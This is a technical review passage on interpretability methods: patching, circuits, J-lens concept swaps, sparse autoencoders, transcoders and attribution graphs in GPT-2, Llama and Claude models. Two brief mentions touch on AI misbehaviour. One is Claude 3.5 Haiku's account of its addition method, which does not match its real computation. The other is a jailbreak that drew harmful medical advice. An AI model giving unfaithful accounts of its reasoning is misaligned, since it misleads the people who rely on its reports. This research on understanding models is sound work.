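The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives several prompts that can be paired with "The Colosseum is in". Patching with a prompt about the Louvre locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching with an Italian translation locates those that represent the language. Components that do the same thing in both runs don't show up. For example, patching between prompts about the countries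 that Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead won't find whatever represents that the answer is a country, because both answers are countries.

### Sufficient and necessary components

The patch described above restores a clean activation in an altered run, and so tests whether the activation is sufficient to bring the answer back. One can also do the reverse and put an altered activation into the clean run, which tests whether the clean activation is necessary. The two tests can disagree. Suppose component C produces the answer from the outputs of A and B:

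| How C works | Restoring one component in the altered run | Breaking one component in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | Only C restores the answer | A, B and C each break it |
| C needs either A or B | A, B and C each restore it | Only C breaks it |

Restoring a late component can also hide the role of earlier ones, because its clean activation already includes their contributions. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone recovers the prediction, even though the model needs the head to make it.

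*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a successful patch identifies one way to control the output, and that other components might have worked as well. It therefore objects when researchers call a patched component "the mechanism" for a behaviour, as they often do. It is a separate question whether the model would have answered a particular input differently without the component, and answering it requires specifying what else stays fixed.

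Ablation removes an activation without using a second prompt. The simplest version sets the activation to zero, but later layers may depend on its usual value, so this can disrupt more than the information being studied. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many prompts, which removes the information that varies between prompts while keeping what they share.

### Tracing a fact

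Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". They then restored the original vector at one position and layer at a time.

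Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. Late vectors at the final position also mattered, which was expected so close to the output, but the effect at the subject's last token was surprising. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

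To check the role of the MLPs, Meng and colleagues restored a vector but kept the later MLPs at that position in their noisy state. Restoring vectors from the lowest layers then lost its effect, while the effect of restoring those from higher layers depended little on the MLPs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject and that attention later copies the result to the final position. Geva and colleagues reached much the same conclusion a year later through knockout experiments.

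The location is less certain than it first appeared. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with 145 pairs of facts, replacing the subject with another real one instead of adding noise, and the peak around layer 16 was no longer prominent. Across their settings, adding noise produced peaks two to five times as high as replacing the subject did.

They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never arise from real text. On another task, an early head that normally detects repeated names largely stopped doing so when its input was noisy. On some arithmetic tasks, replacing tokens gave sharper peaks than adding noise. They don't dismiss the results obtained with noise, but they recommend replacing tokens because the altered prompt is then ordinary text.

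### A circuit for choosing between two names

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, rather than John, the subject. The model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference was 3.56.

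Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a component. Path patching sends the replaced activation only along chosen paths, for example from one head directly to the logits, and so separates a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names. The resulting circuit has 26 attention heads and three main steps:

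1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and write down where. Induction heads are among them.
2. At the final position, other heads collect this signal and change the queries of the next group so that it avoids "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The second step depends more on the position of the first "John" than on the name itself, so these heads pass on a kind of pointer. This suggested a way to mislead the model. When a sentence in between mentioned Mary a second time, both names were repeated, and the model preferred the wrong one 23% of the time. When the sentence mentioned John again instead, the model made this error only 0.4% of the time. The researchers admit that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

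The circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name when every head outside it was mean-ablated, but a much simpler circuit did about as well. A more demanding test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compares their preferences for the right name. The preferences stayed close when the heads were chosen at random. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads for which they differed by up to 3.09 logits, almost the size of the original preference, so the circuit is missing something important. The researchers also didn't explain the MLPs, although the model couldn't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

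### Self-repair after ablation

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the preference for "Mary" fell by only 5% because other heads took over. Before the removal, some of these backup heads behaved much like name movers, while others attended to both names or mainly to John. The researchers guess that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy.

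Self-repair makes ablation understate a component's role. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. If a head normally adds 3 to the right answer's logit and later components restore 2.1, removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.9. That effect is still detectable, but in the name-mover experiment it was barely detectable. Path patching helps because it can measure a head's direct contribution while holding the other heads' outputs fixed.

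### Whether models find the middle step of a two-hop question

A two-hop question tests whether a model can use one recalled fact to look up another. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The intermediate answer, Stevie Wonder, is not in the prompt.

"Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?" tests two hops separately: from a description of Stevie Wonder to Wonder himself, and from Wonder to his mother. The first test checks whether a prompt that describes Wonder raises the model's internal recall of him more than a prompt that describes somebody else. The second strengthens that recall and checks whether the model makes better use of what it knows about his mother. For some types of relation, the model used both hops in more than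 80% of prompts. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first hop but only moderate for the second. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

A correct answer may also come from a shortcut, like the direct link from Salzburg to Vienna. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) includes a prompt about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" just because texts about her often mention that country. Such tests therefore need to exclude questions whose subject or relation often appears with the answer in the training data.

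Because layers run in a fixed order, a model may answer wrongly if it retrieves the intermediate fact too late to use it. Biran and colleagues tested for this in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) with a method called back-patching. They took the vector at one position from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer and let the model continue, so the layers in between processed it again. This corrected some wrong answers.

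Back-patching worked both at the end of the phrase describing the intermediate entity and at the prompt's last token. In the LLaMA models it worked more often at the last token, which suggests that the second hop fails more often than the first. For LLaMA 2 13B, the useful vectors at the last token came mostly from upper layers, where the model resolves the second hop. Because the method also gives the model extra computation, a corrected answer doesn't prove that timing was the only problem.

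*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines questions with two to four hops and argues that the idea of each hop occupying later layers than the one before doesn't fully explain how models answer them. It proposes a more intuition-like mechanism. If that is right, the order in which concepts become readable is a poor guide to the order of computation. A more direct test is to change the intermediate concept and see when the change takes effect.

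### Swapping spider for ant

Gurnee and colleagues ran this test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using the vectors that the J-lens assigns to tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations at every position, the model's top answer became "6".

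Let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". The swap is

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c\big)$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which works out how much of each vector the activation contains even if the two overlap. If $h$ contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", $h_{\text{new}}$ contains 0.5 and 3. Everything at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

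On 50 two-hop prompts, replacing a concept with a random one from the same category made the answer that fitted the new concept the top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and 70% on Opus 4.5. A swap can also change a decision. In one experiment, the prompt contained a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, followed by a statement that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model had to reply with one letter. The readout contained words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping the two strategies reversed the choice in both cases.

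As with France and Paris, the "spider" vector might work only because it overlaps with the vector for "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves. If overlap were the explanation, both swaps would take effect at the same depth, but in Sonnet 4.5 the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier than the answer swap.

The same result is evidence against an alternative explanation that Nanda raises in his review. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "Frenchness" with "is a capital city" and arrive at Paris without using France as a separate step. In that case, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well. Nanda thinks this is unlikely for Sonnet 4.5, but it may explain his weaker two-hop result on Qwen, where the questions were easier.

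### Which part of the representation has the effect

J-lens vectors account for only a small share of an activation, so the answer could depend on another part. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each intermediate concept without using the lens. For the China probe, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediate concepts.

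They split each probe into a sum of 25 J-lens vectors, which typically explained 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. On 90 two-hop prompts, they swapped one part at a time:

| What they exchanged | Answers that followed the new concept |
|---|---|
| The concepts' J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probes | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original values | 6% |

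Comparing the last two rows suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, since little of its effect is left when that route is blocked. Even the better swaps fail on about 40% of prompts, so they don't capture everything the model uses.

The J-space part mattered even more when the model had to think of a sport and name it. It made up only 6–7% of the variance for such concepts, but swapping it brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. Some advantage is expected here because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words. The two-hop result is more informative because the model never outputs the intermediate concept.

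### One concept, several uses

If "France" has one shared representation, changing it should change the answers to all questions about France accordingly. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the representation of France for that of China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap produced the right answer for China each time.

They then tried countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for number tokens.

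### Tasks that ignore the swap

Information can be present in the J-space without affecting the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space across the tokens of the accompanying question.

| Task | Original answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
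| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the readout about equally often for all the tasks. But the swap changed nearly every answer about the language and had little effect on continuing the text or detecting a foreign sentence.

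The researchers left the Spanish passage itself unchanged, so the model could have continued from that. A second experiment addresses this by making the swap at every position. The model read text with lines of fairly constant width and either continued it or answered a question about the width. A swap that turned numbers in the forties into numbers in the sixties changed the reported width from 46 to 65. When the model had to give only the first letter of the number, its answer changed from F to S. But when it continued the text, it broke the line in the same place as before.

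In that last case, number words hardly appeared in the readout, although the model needed some measure of width to break the line correctly. Gurnee and colleagues call such processing automatic and contrast it with flexible tasks, in which the model reports a piece of information or combines it with something else. They use "automatic" to mean that the processing doesn't depend on the J-space, so the word may not match what people do without thinking.

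### Removing the J-space

A broader test removes the J-space instead of changing one concept in it. At each position, across a band of layers, the researchers removed the activation's components along the ten strongest J-lens vectors. They kept the components for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't simply delete the answer. Heavier versions of the ablation covered more layers.

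| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even for the heaviest ablation | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, sentiment, judging grammar |
| Well below the intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, trivia, analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher |

The heaviest ablation reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to near zero. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, perhaps because the text held the intermediate results instead.

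Most predictions on ordinary text changed far less. Those that did change often depended on something the model had inferred from the wider context, such as the topic of a medical paper or the nationality of a botanist. Without the J-space, the model gave a fluent but more generic continuation.

Some of the drop in performance may come from the difficulty of producing an answer rather than of reasoning towards it. Performance held steady on tasks where the answer was in the prompt or was one of a few options. In most of the tasks where it fell, the model had to produce the answer itself. It fell even on trivia questions, which need only one fact, but not on multiple-choice questions.

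Removing the J-space from layers 38 to 54 also made Sonnet 4.5 narrate its stream of consciousness in detached, mechanical language, though it stayed fluent. Other changes of the same size had little effect. Removing the J-space had the same effect when the model described how another person felt while waiting for bad news, so the effect isn't limited to descriptions of itself.

### Patches that create the effect they measure

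Swapping part of an activation can produce a combination that never occurs naturally. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can mislead. For example, a network could turn an input $x$ into three numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and output twice the second number plus the third. The output is always $x$. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second would have one if it weren't always zero.

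For $x = 1$ the three numbers are (1, 0, 1), and for $x = 3$ they are (3, 0, 3). Patching from the second input to the first along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. This matches the output for $x = 3$, so the patch appears completely successful, even though the direction leaves out the third number, which carries the signal. The patch works because the difference in the first number, which the output ignores, has activated the dormant second number.

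Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They searched for single directions that encoded which name came first and patched them between sentences with the names in opposite orders. They then measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name, where a reduction of over 100% means the average preference reversed.

| What they patched at the last position | Reduction |
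|---|---|
| The whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that the MLP's output matrix ignores | 13.5% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Patching the whole MLP didn't have the intended effect, so it is suspicious that patching a single direction within it did. The residual-stream direction is consistent with both the full patch and what was already known about the circuit. Makelov and colleagues argue that illusions are less likely in the residual stream, because the output matrix of an MLP in GPT-2 small discards at least three quarters of the dimensions it receives.

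Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, respond that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that rotating the axes of their small network makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one, but they argue that in their real examples such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the model. Under either definition, patching the whole component is a useful check on a result from patching one direction within it.

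The J-lens swaps are less prone to this problem because they act on the residual stream and their vectors come from averages over ordinary text, not from a search for directions that change a particular answer. They can still produce unusual activations, especially at double strength. Nanda expects errors in the lens to matter more for interventions than for readouts. An ablation removes only part of a concept, and increasing its strength to remove the rest also adds more of the error.

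### Circuits that serve many tasks

A component can be necessary for a task because the model needs it for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this on five open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition and science questions. Patching every component separately would have taken too long, so they used two approximations. The main one, EAP-IG, multiplies the difference between a component's clean and altered activations by the gradient of the score.

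For each example, they took the top 10% of components as its circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half the examples. They measured how much of each example's circuit the task circuit covered, and how much more a task suffered from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's. With EAP-IG, the results were:

| Unit | Median share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers | Extra accuracy lost |
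|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole components therefore recur across examples but aren't specific to a task, while circuits made of neurons are specific but vary from one example to the next. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, including 14 MLPs and a head that mostly attended to the start marker. Li and Subramani point out that such sharing may be how the model generalises, in which case the shared components deserve study. The addition circuit was more task-specific than the others. Removing the components found only in that circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

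The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. For the same task, the component circuits found by the two approximations had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. The circuits EAP-IG found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Models also differ in how many heads a task depends on. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, counted the heads one must remove to cut a model's performance by 80%. Pythia uses standard attention, while in Qwen2.5 several query heads share one set of keys and values.

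| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names | 2 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 22 | 6 |
| Recalling facts that all models in the family know | 50 | 1 |

The Pythia circuits also changed with the prompts. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version, the count for factual recall was 4 on all the facts this model knew and 93 on the easier facts that the smaller versions also knew. In Qwen2.5, the same heads dominated in both cases.

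Venkatesh concludes that shared keys and values concentrate circuits and make large models easier to study. The comparison isn't quite even, because six query heads share each set of keys and values in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and disabling a set affects all six. The critical heads for names and for facts were both in the model's first attention layer, so these two very different tasks could both depend on some general processing of the input. Removing heads elsewhere did no comparable damage, but Venkatesh didn't test whether the first layer's heads matter just as much for unrelated tasks. The two model families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, so isolating the effect of sharing keys and values would require models that are otherwise identical.

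## Decomposing activations into features and drawing graphs of the computation

Researchers can use patching to find which heads, MLPs or neurons an answer depends on. But whole heads and MLPs are used in almost every task, and single neurons often seem to respond to unrelated things. From about 2023, many researchers therefore trained a second network to split activations into features, then looked for circuits made of those features.

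### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation $h$, computes how active each feature in a large dictionary is, and rebuilds the activation from the active ones:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a feature's direction, with length 1. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has dimensions, because the superposition hypothesis says that the model does too. Training minimises

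$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so that few features are active at once.

Suppose $h$ is (3, 3) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two directions can rebuild $h$ with a total activity of 3 + 3 = 6. The diagonal direction can do it alone with 4.24, so the penalty favours the diagonal. But the penalty also shrinks the diagonal feature's activity. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest at 3.74 rather than 4.24. Later versions avoid this shrinkage, for example by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ most active features.

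An SAE learns its features without a preset list of concepts. Researchers label each feature afterwards, mainly from the texts that activate it most. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature activated on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. Researchers also use such features to steer models.

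The dictionary's size affects what counts as a feature, since a larger SAE often splits one feature into several narrower ones. SAEs can also find interpretable features in transformers with random weights, so a recognisable theme isn't proof of learned computation. The usual summary scores often fail to distinguish these features from those of a trained model.

SAEs also lose information. To measure how much, researchers can run the model on $\hat h$ instead of $h$ and check how much worse it predicts the next token. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) argued that the usual way of reporting this measurement understates the damage, because a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Using training compute as the measure instead, he estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict no better than one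 trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI gave a figure of about a tenth for GPT-4 in the same year. A circuit study has to insert SAEs at many layers, so the errors can add up.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes a state but not how the model gets from one state to the next. It may find "Texas" in one layer and "Austin" in a later one while the MLPs in between remain opaque. A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary but learns a different task. It reads an MLP's input and predicts its output:

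$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h) - \hat y(h)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

If feature $i$ writes in direction $d_i$ and a later feature $j$ reads along direction $e_j$, then $i$ adds $f_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$ to the input of $j$ through the residual stream, where $f_i$ is the activation of $i$. The product $e_j \cdot d_i$ is the same for every prompt.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the cross-layer transcoder in 2025. Each of its features reads from one layer but can write to the outputs of all MLPs from that layer onwards:

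$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_d^{\ell' \to \ell} f_{\ell'}$$

Models often strengthen the same feature over many layers. Separate transcoders for each layer would show this as a long chain of near-copies, which a cross-layer transcoder can represent as one feature. But a cross-layer transcoder can also skip real steps. If the model derives B from A in layer 5 and C from B in layer 6, the transcoder may learn to predict C directly from A, leaving out the step through B.

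### Building an attribution graph

For one prompt, an attribution graph shows which features contributed to which others and to the output. Ameisen and colleagues build it in six steps.

1. **Substitute the MLPs.** The transcoder's output takes the place of each MLP's. The researchers add whatever the transcoder got wrong on this prompt as an error term at each layer and position, so the output is exactly the original model's.
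2. **Freeze attention.** Attention weights and normalisation scales stay at the values they had in the original run. Every route from one feature to the next is now linear.
3. **Compute linear effects.** The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the activity of $s$ times the sum of the weights along all routes between them. Some routes stay at one position, and others pass through the OV circuits of attention heads.
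4. **Prune.** The researchers remove features and links that have little influence on the output. This typically removed about 90% of the nodes and lost about a fifth of the explained behaviour.
5. **Group.** They combine features that seem to play the same role into one supernode, by hand.
6. **Test by intervention.** They suppress or strengthen a group in the original model and compare the effects with those that the graph predicts.

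A calculation with invented numbers shows what the third step produces. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives these contributions:

| Source | Activity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| "say a capital" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Dallas" | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Error terms | – | – | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 8.0 |

In the graph, "Texas" accounts for half of the input, and a tenth is unexplained. This implies that removing "Texas" would halve the input, but doing so could also change attention in the real model, so only the sixth step can confirm the prediction.

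### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, the features for "Dallas" activate a group of features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals in general. Both groups feed features that promote "Austin".

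The graph also links "Dallas" directly to "Austin" without going through Texas, so the model combines a real two-hop inference with the kind of shortcut that two-hop tests are designed to exclude.

When the researchers suppressed one group of features, the groups downstream of it weakened, mostly as the graph predicted. They then suppressed the Texas features and added features recorded on prompts about other places. With California's features, the answer became "Sacramento", and with Georgia's it became "Atlanta". British Columbia gave "Victoria", China gave "Beijing" and the Byzantine Empire gave "Constantinople", though some of these swaps needed a stronger intervention. The swaps act on the original model, so the result doesn't depend on the transcoder having captured everything. The result shows that later layers look up a capital for whatever place these features represent.

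### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

The J-lens readout of a three-step calculation displayed the intermediate results but not how the model obtained them. Attribution graphs fill in some of this for simple addition. For "36+59=", Lindsey and colleagues found two routes running in parallel:

- One route estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
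- The other route computes the last digit exactly. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which promotes answers ending in 5.

Only one number close to 92 ends in 5, so the two routes together give 95. The feature for 6 + 9 works like an entry in a table of memorised sums. It was also active in texts that never mention addition, such as a citation where the model had to infer the year from a journal's volume number.

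When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from texts about arithmetic, and learned to do the calculation separately during training. The same study traced how the model plans rhymes.

### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so they are a poor guide to what happens on an average prompt. Reading a graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took hours.

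The transcoder's errors are one reason for failure. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer test model with a cross-layer transcoder, without adding the error terms. Even with their largest transcoder, the model's top next token matched the original's on only about half of a varied set of prompts. Adding the error terms restores the original output, but they have no labels and no inputs in the graph. If an important step happens inside one, the graph can't show what the step was or what led to it.

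### Explaining where a head looked

Freezing attention also hides why a head attends where it does. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, an attention head may copy the letter of the right option to the last position. The graph shows the letter being copied but not why the head attended to that option rather than another, even though this is the step that selects the answer.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this later in 2025. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so if the residual streams at both positions are sums of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

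$$\frac{(W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \approx \sum_{f,\,g} a_f\, a_g\, \frac{(W_Q d_f)\cdot(W_K d_g)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here $f$ runs over the features active at position $i$, $g$ over those at position $j$, and $a$ is a feature's activity. In a multiple-choice question, a large term may pair a feature for "about to give an answer" with a feature for "this option is correct". The graph can then continue backwards from the second feature to whatever activated it.

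With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 such terms for each pair of positions. These terms explain the pair's attention score, but a position with a high score still gets little attention weight if another position scores higher. A full explanation therefore has to cover the competing positions as well.

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) splits attention scores among earlier heads and MLPs instead of features, so it doesn't require training a second network. The method works backwards from the output. At each head or MLP, it divides the credit among the earlier components that made the head attend where it did or made the MLP's neurons fire. The credit has a sign, so the method keeps components that suppress an answer, which Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes can miss.

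On the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 small, the method recovered the three known connections between groups of heads, including whether each one changed queries, keys or values. It gave the right name more credit than any other token in 97 of 100 prompts. In the Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, it did so for every prompt. These tests all use versions of one well-studied task, and a list of components doesn't show the content they pass on.

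### Counting characters on a curve

SAEs and transcoders assume that a feature is a single direction that is more or less active. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a case where this assumption is misleading. Text wrapped at a fixed width has a line break wherever the next word wouldn't fit. To predict the breaks, Claude 3.5 Haiku needs the number of characters in the current line, the line width and the length of the next word. It receives none of these numbers, because its input consists of tokens of different lengths.

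The researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a curve that winds through the residual stream, and six dimensions account for about 95% of their variation. The curve is a compromise between a straight line and a separate dimension for each count. On a straight line, neighbouring counts such as 41 and 42 would be hard to tell apart because they would differ only by a small step in the same direction. Separate dimensions would make the counts easy to tell apart but would take up 150 dimensions.

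A learned dictionary splits this curve into about ten features for the count, each active over a range that overlaps with its neighbours' ranges. Each feature has a sensible label, but together they describe a single continuous quantity. A graph of the computation therefore has many links between pieces of the curve where one geometric operation would be enough.

That operation is approximately a rotation. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model stores the count $c$ as a point on a circle, $(\cos\theta c, \sin\theta c)$, and the line width $w$ in the same way. If an attention head's QK circuit rotates one of the points by $5\theta$ before comparing them, the dot product is

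$$\cos\big(\theta\,(w - c - 5)\big)$$

which is highest when exactly five characters remain. In the real model, several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a fine estimate of the space left. The model represents the space left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. A single flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't.

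To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the activation in these few dimensions with the average for another count, and the model's line breaks moved accordingly. A count stored on a curve like this one need not involve number words, which may explain why, in a later experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping number words in the J-space changed the width that the model reported but not where it broke the line.

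### Graphs made of neurons

A learned dictionary can add errors and split curves into pieces, so one alternative is to build the graph from units the model already has. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses MLP neurons and automates the grouping and labelling that earlier studies did by hand. Previous work by Arora found that circuits of neurons can be about as small as circuits of SAE features.

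Their method leaves the model's forward run intact, so it needs no error terms. Only the backward calculation of effects is simplified. It treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a constant, and it blocks effects that pass through queries and keys. These graphs therefore have the same blind spot as Anthropic's original ones and don't explain why a head attended where it did. A neuron with activation $m$ gets the score

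$$\alpha = m\,\frac{\partial\,\text{target}}{\partial m}$$

where the target is the sum of the five highest logits. The graph keeps neurons that account for at least 0.5% of the target.

ADAG then describes each neuron by two lists, one of how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and one of how much the neuron contributed to each candidate output. It groups neurons whose lists are similar. The similarity of two neurons is the harmonic mean of their similarities on the two lists, with negative values set to zero. Two neurons that score 0.9 on inputs and 0.1 on outputs get 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. This scoring keeps apart neurons that respond to the same tokens but push the answer in opposite directions.

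One language model writes a description of each group, and another tries to predict the group's scores from the description alone. On prompts like the one about Dallas, Arora and colleagues compared the automatic descriptions with human ones for eight groups in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Average correlation between predicted and actual scores | Human description | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|
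| Which input tokens matter | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Which outputs the group promotes | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The groups included "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". This is nearly the same two-step route, found in a different model with a method that uses no transcoder. Arora and colleagues also found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak that made the model give harmful medical advice.

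They also found a weakness in the usual way of labelling neurons, which is to look at the few words around the places where a neuron fires. Beyond the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens weren't enough to explain a typical neuron's activation. Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits vary between examples of the same task, which is still a problem for graphs of this kind. Grouping may reduce this problem if different neurons play the same role in different examples.

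### Decomposing the weights

Features describe what passes through a network, but the weights do the computing. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey of the interpretability company Goodfire therefore split up the weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent reads along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. $\Delta$ is the remainder, which training keeps small. There can be more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition.

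The aim is for each token to need only a few subcomponents. A small network estimates each subcomponent's importance at each position as a value $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The researchers then multiply each subcomponent by a factor $m_c$ anywhere between $g_c$ and 1. If $g_c$ is 1, the subcomponent stays unchanged, and if $g_c$ is 0, the factor can shrink it by any amount, including to zero. Training requires the model's output to stay nearly the same for any allowed choice of factors.

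The method searches for the combination of factors that damages the output most and trains against that, because removing all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once can miss effects that cancel out. Suppose A adds 3 to a logit and B subtracts 3. Removing either one alone changes the logit by 3, but removing both changes nothing, so both would seem irrelevant in a test that only removed them together.

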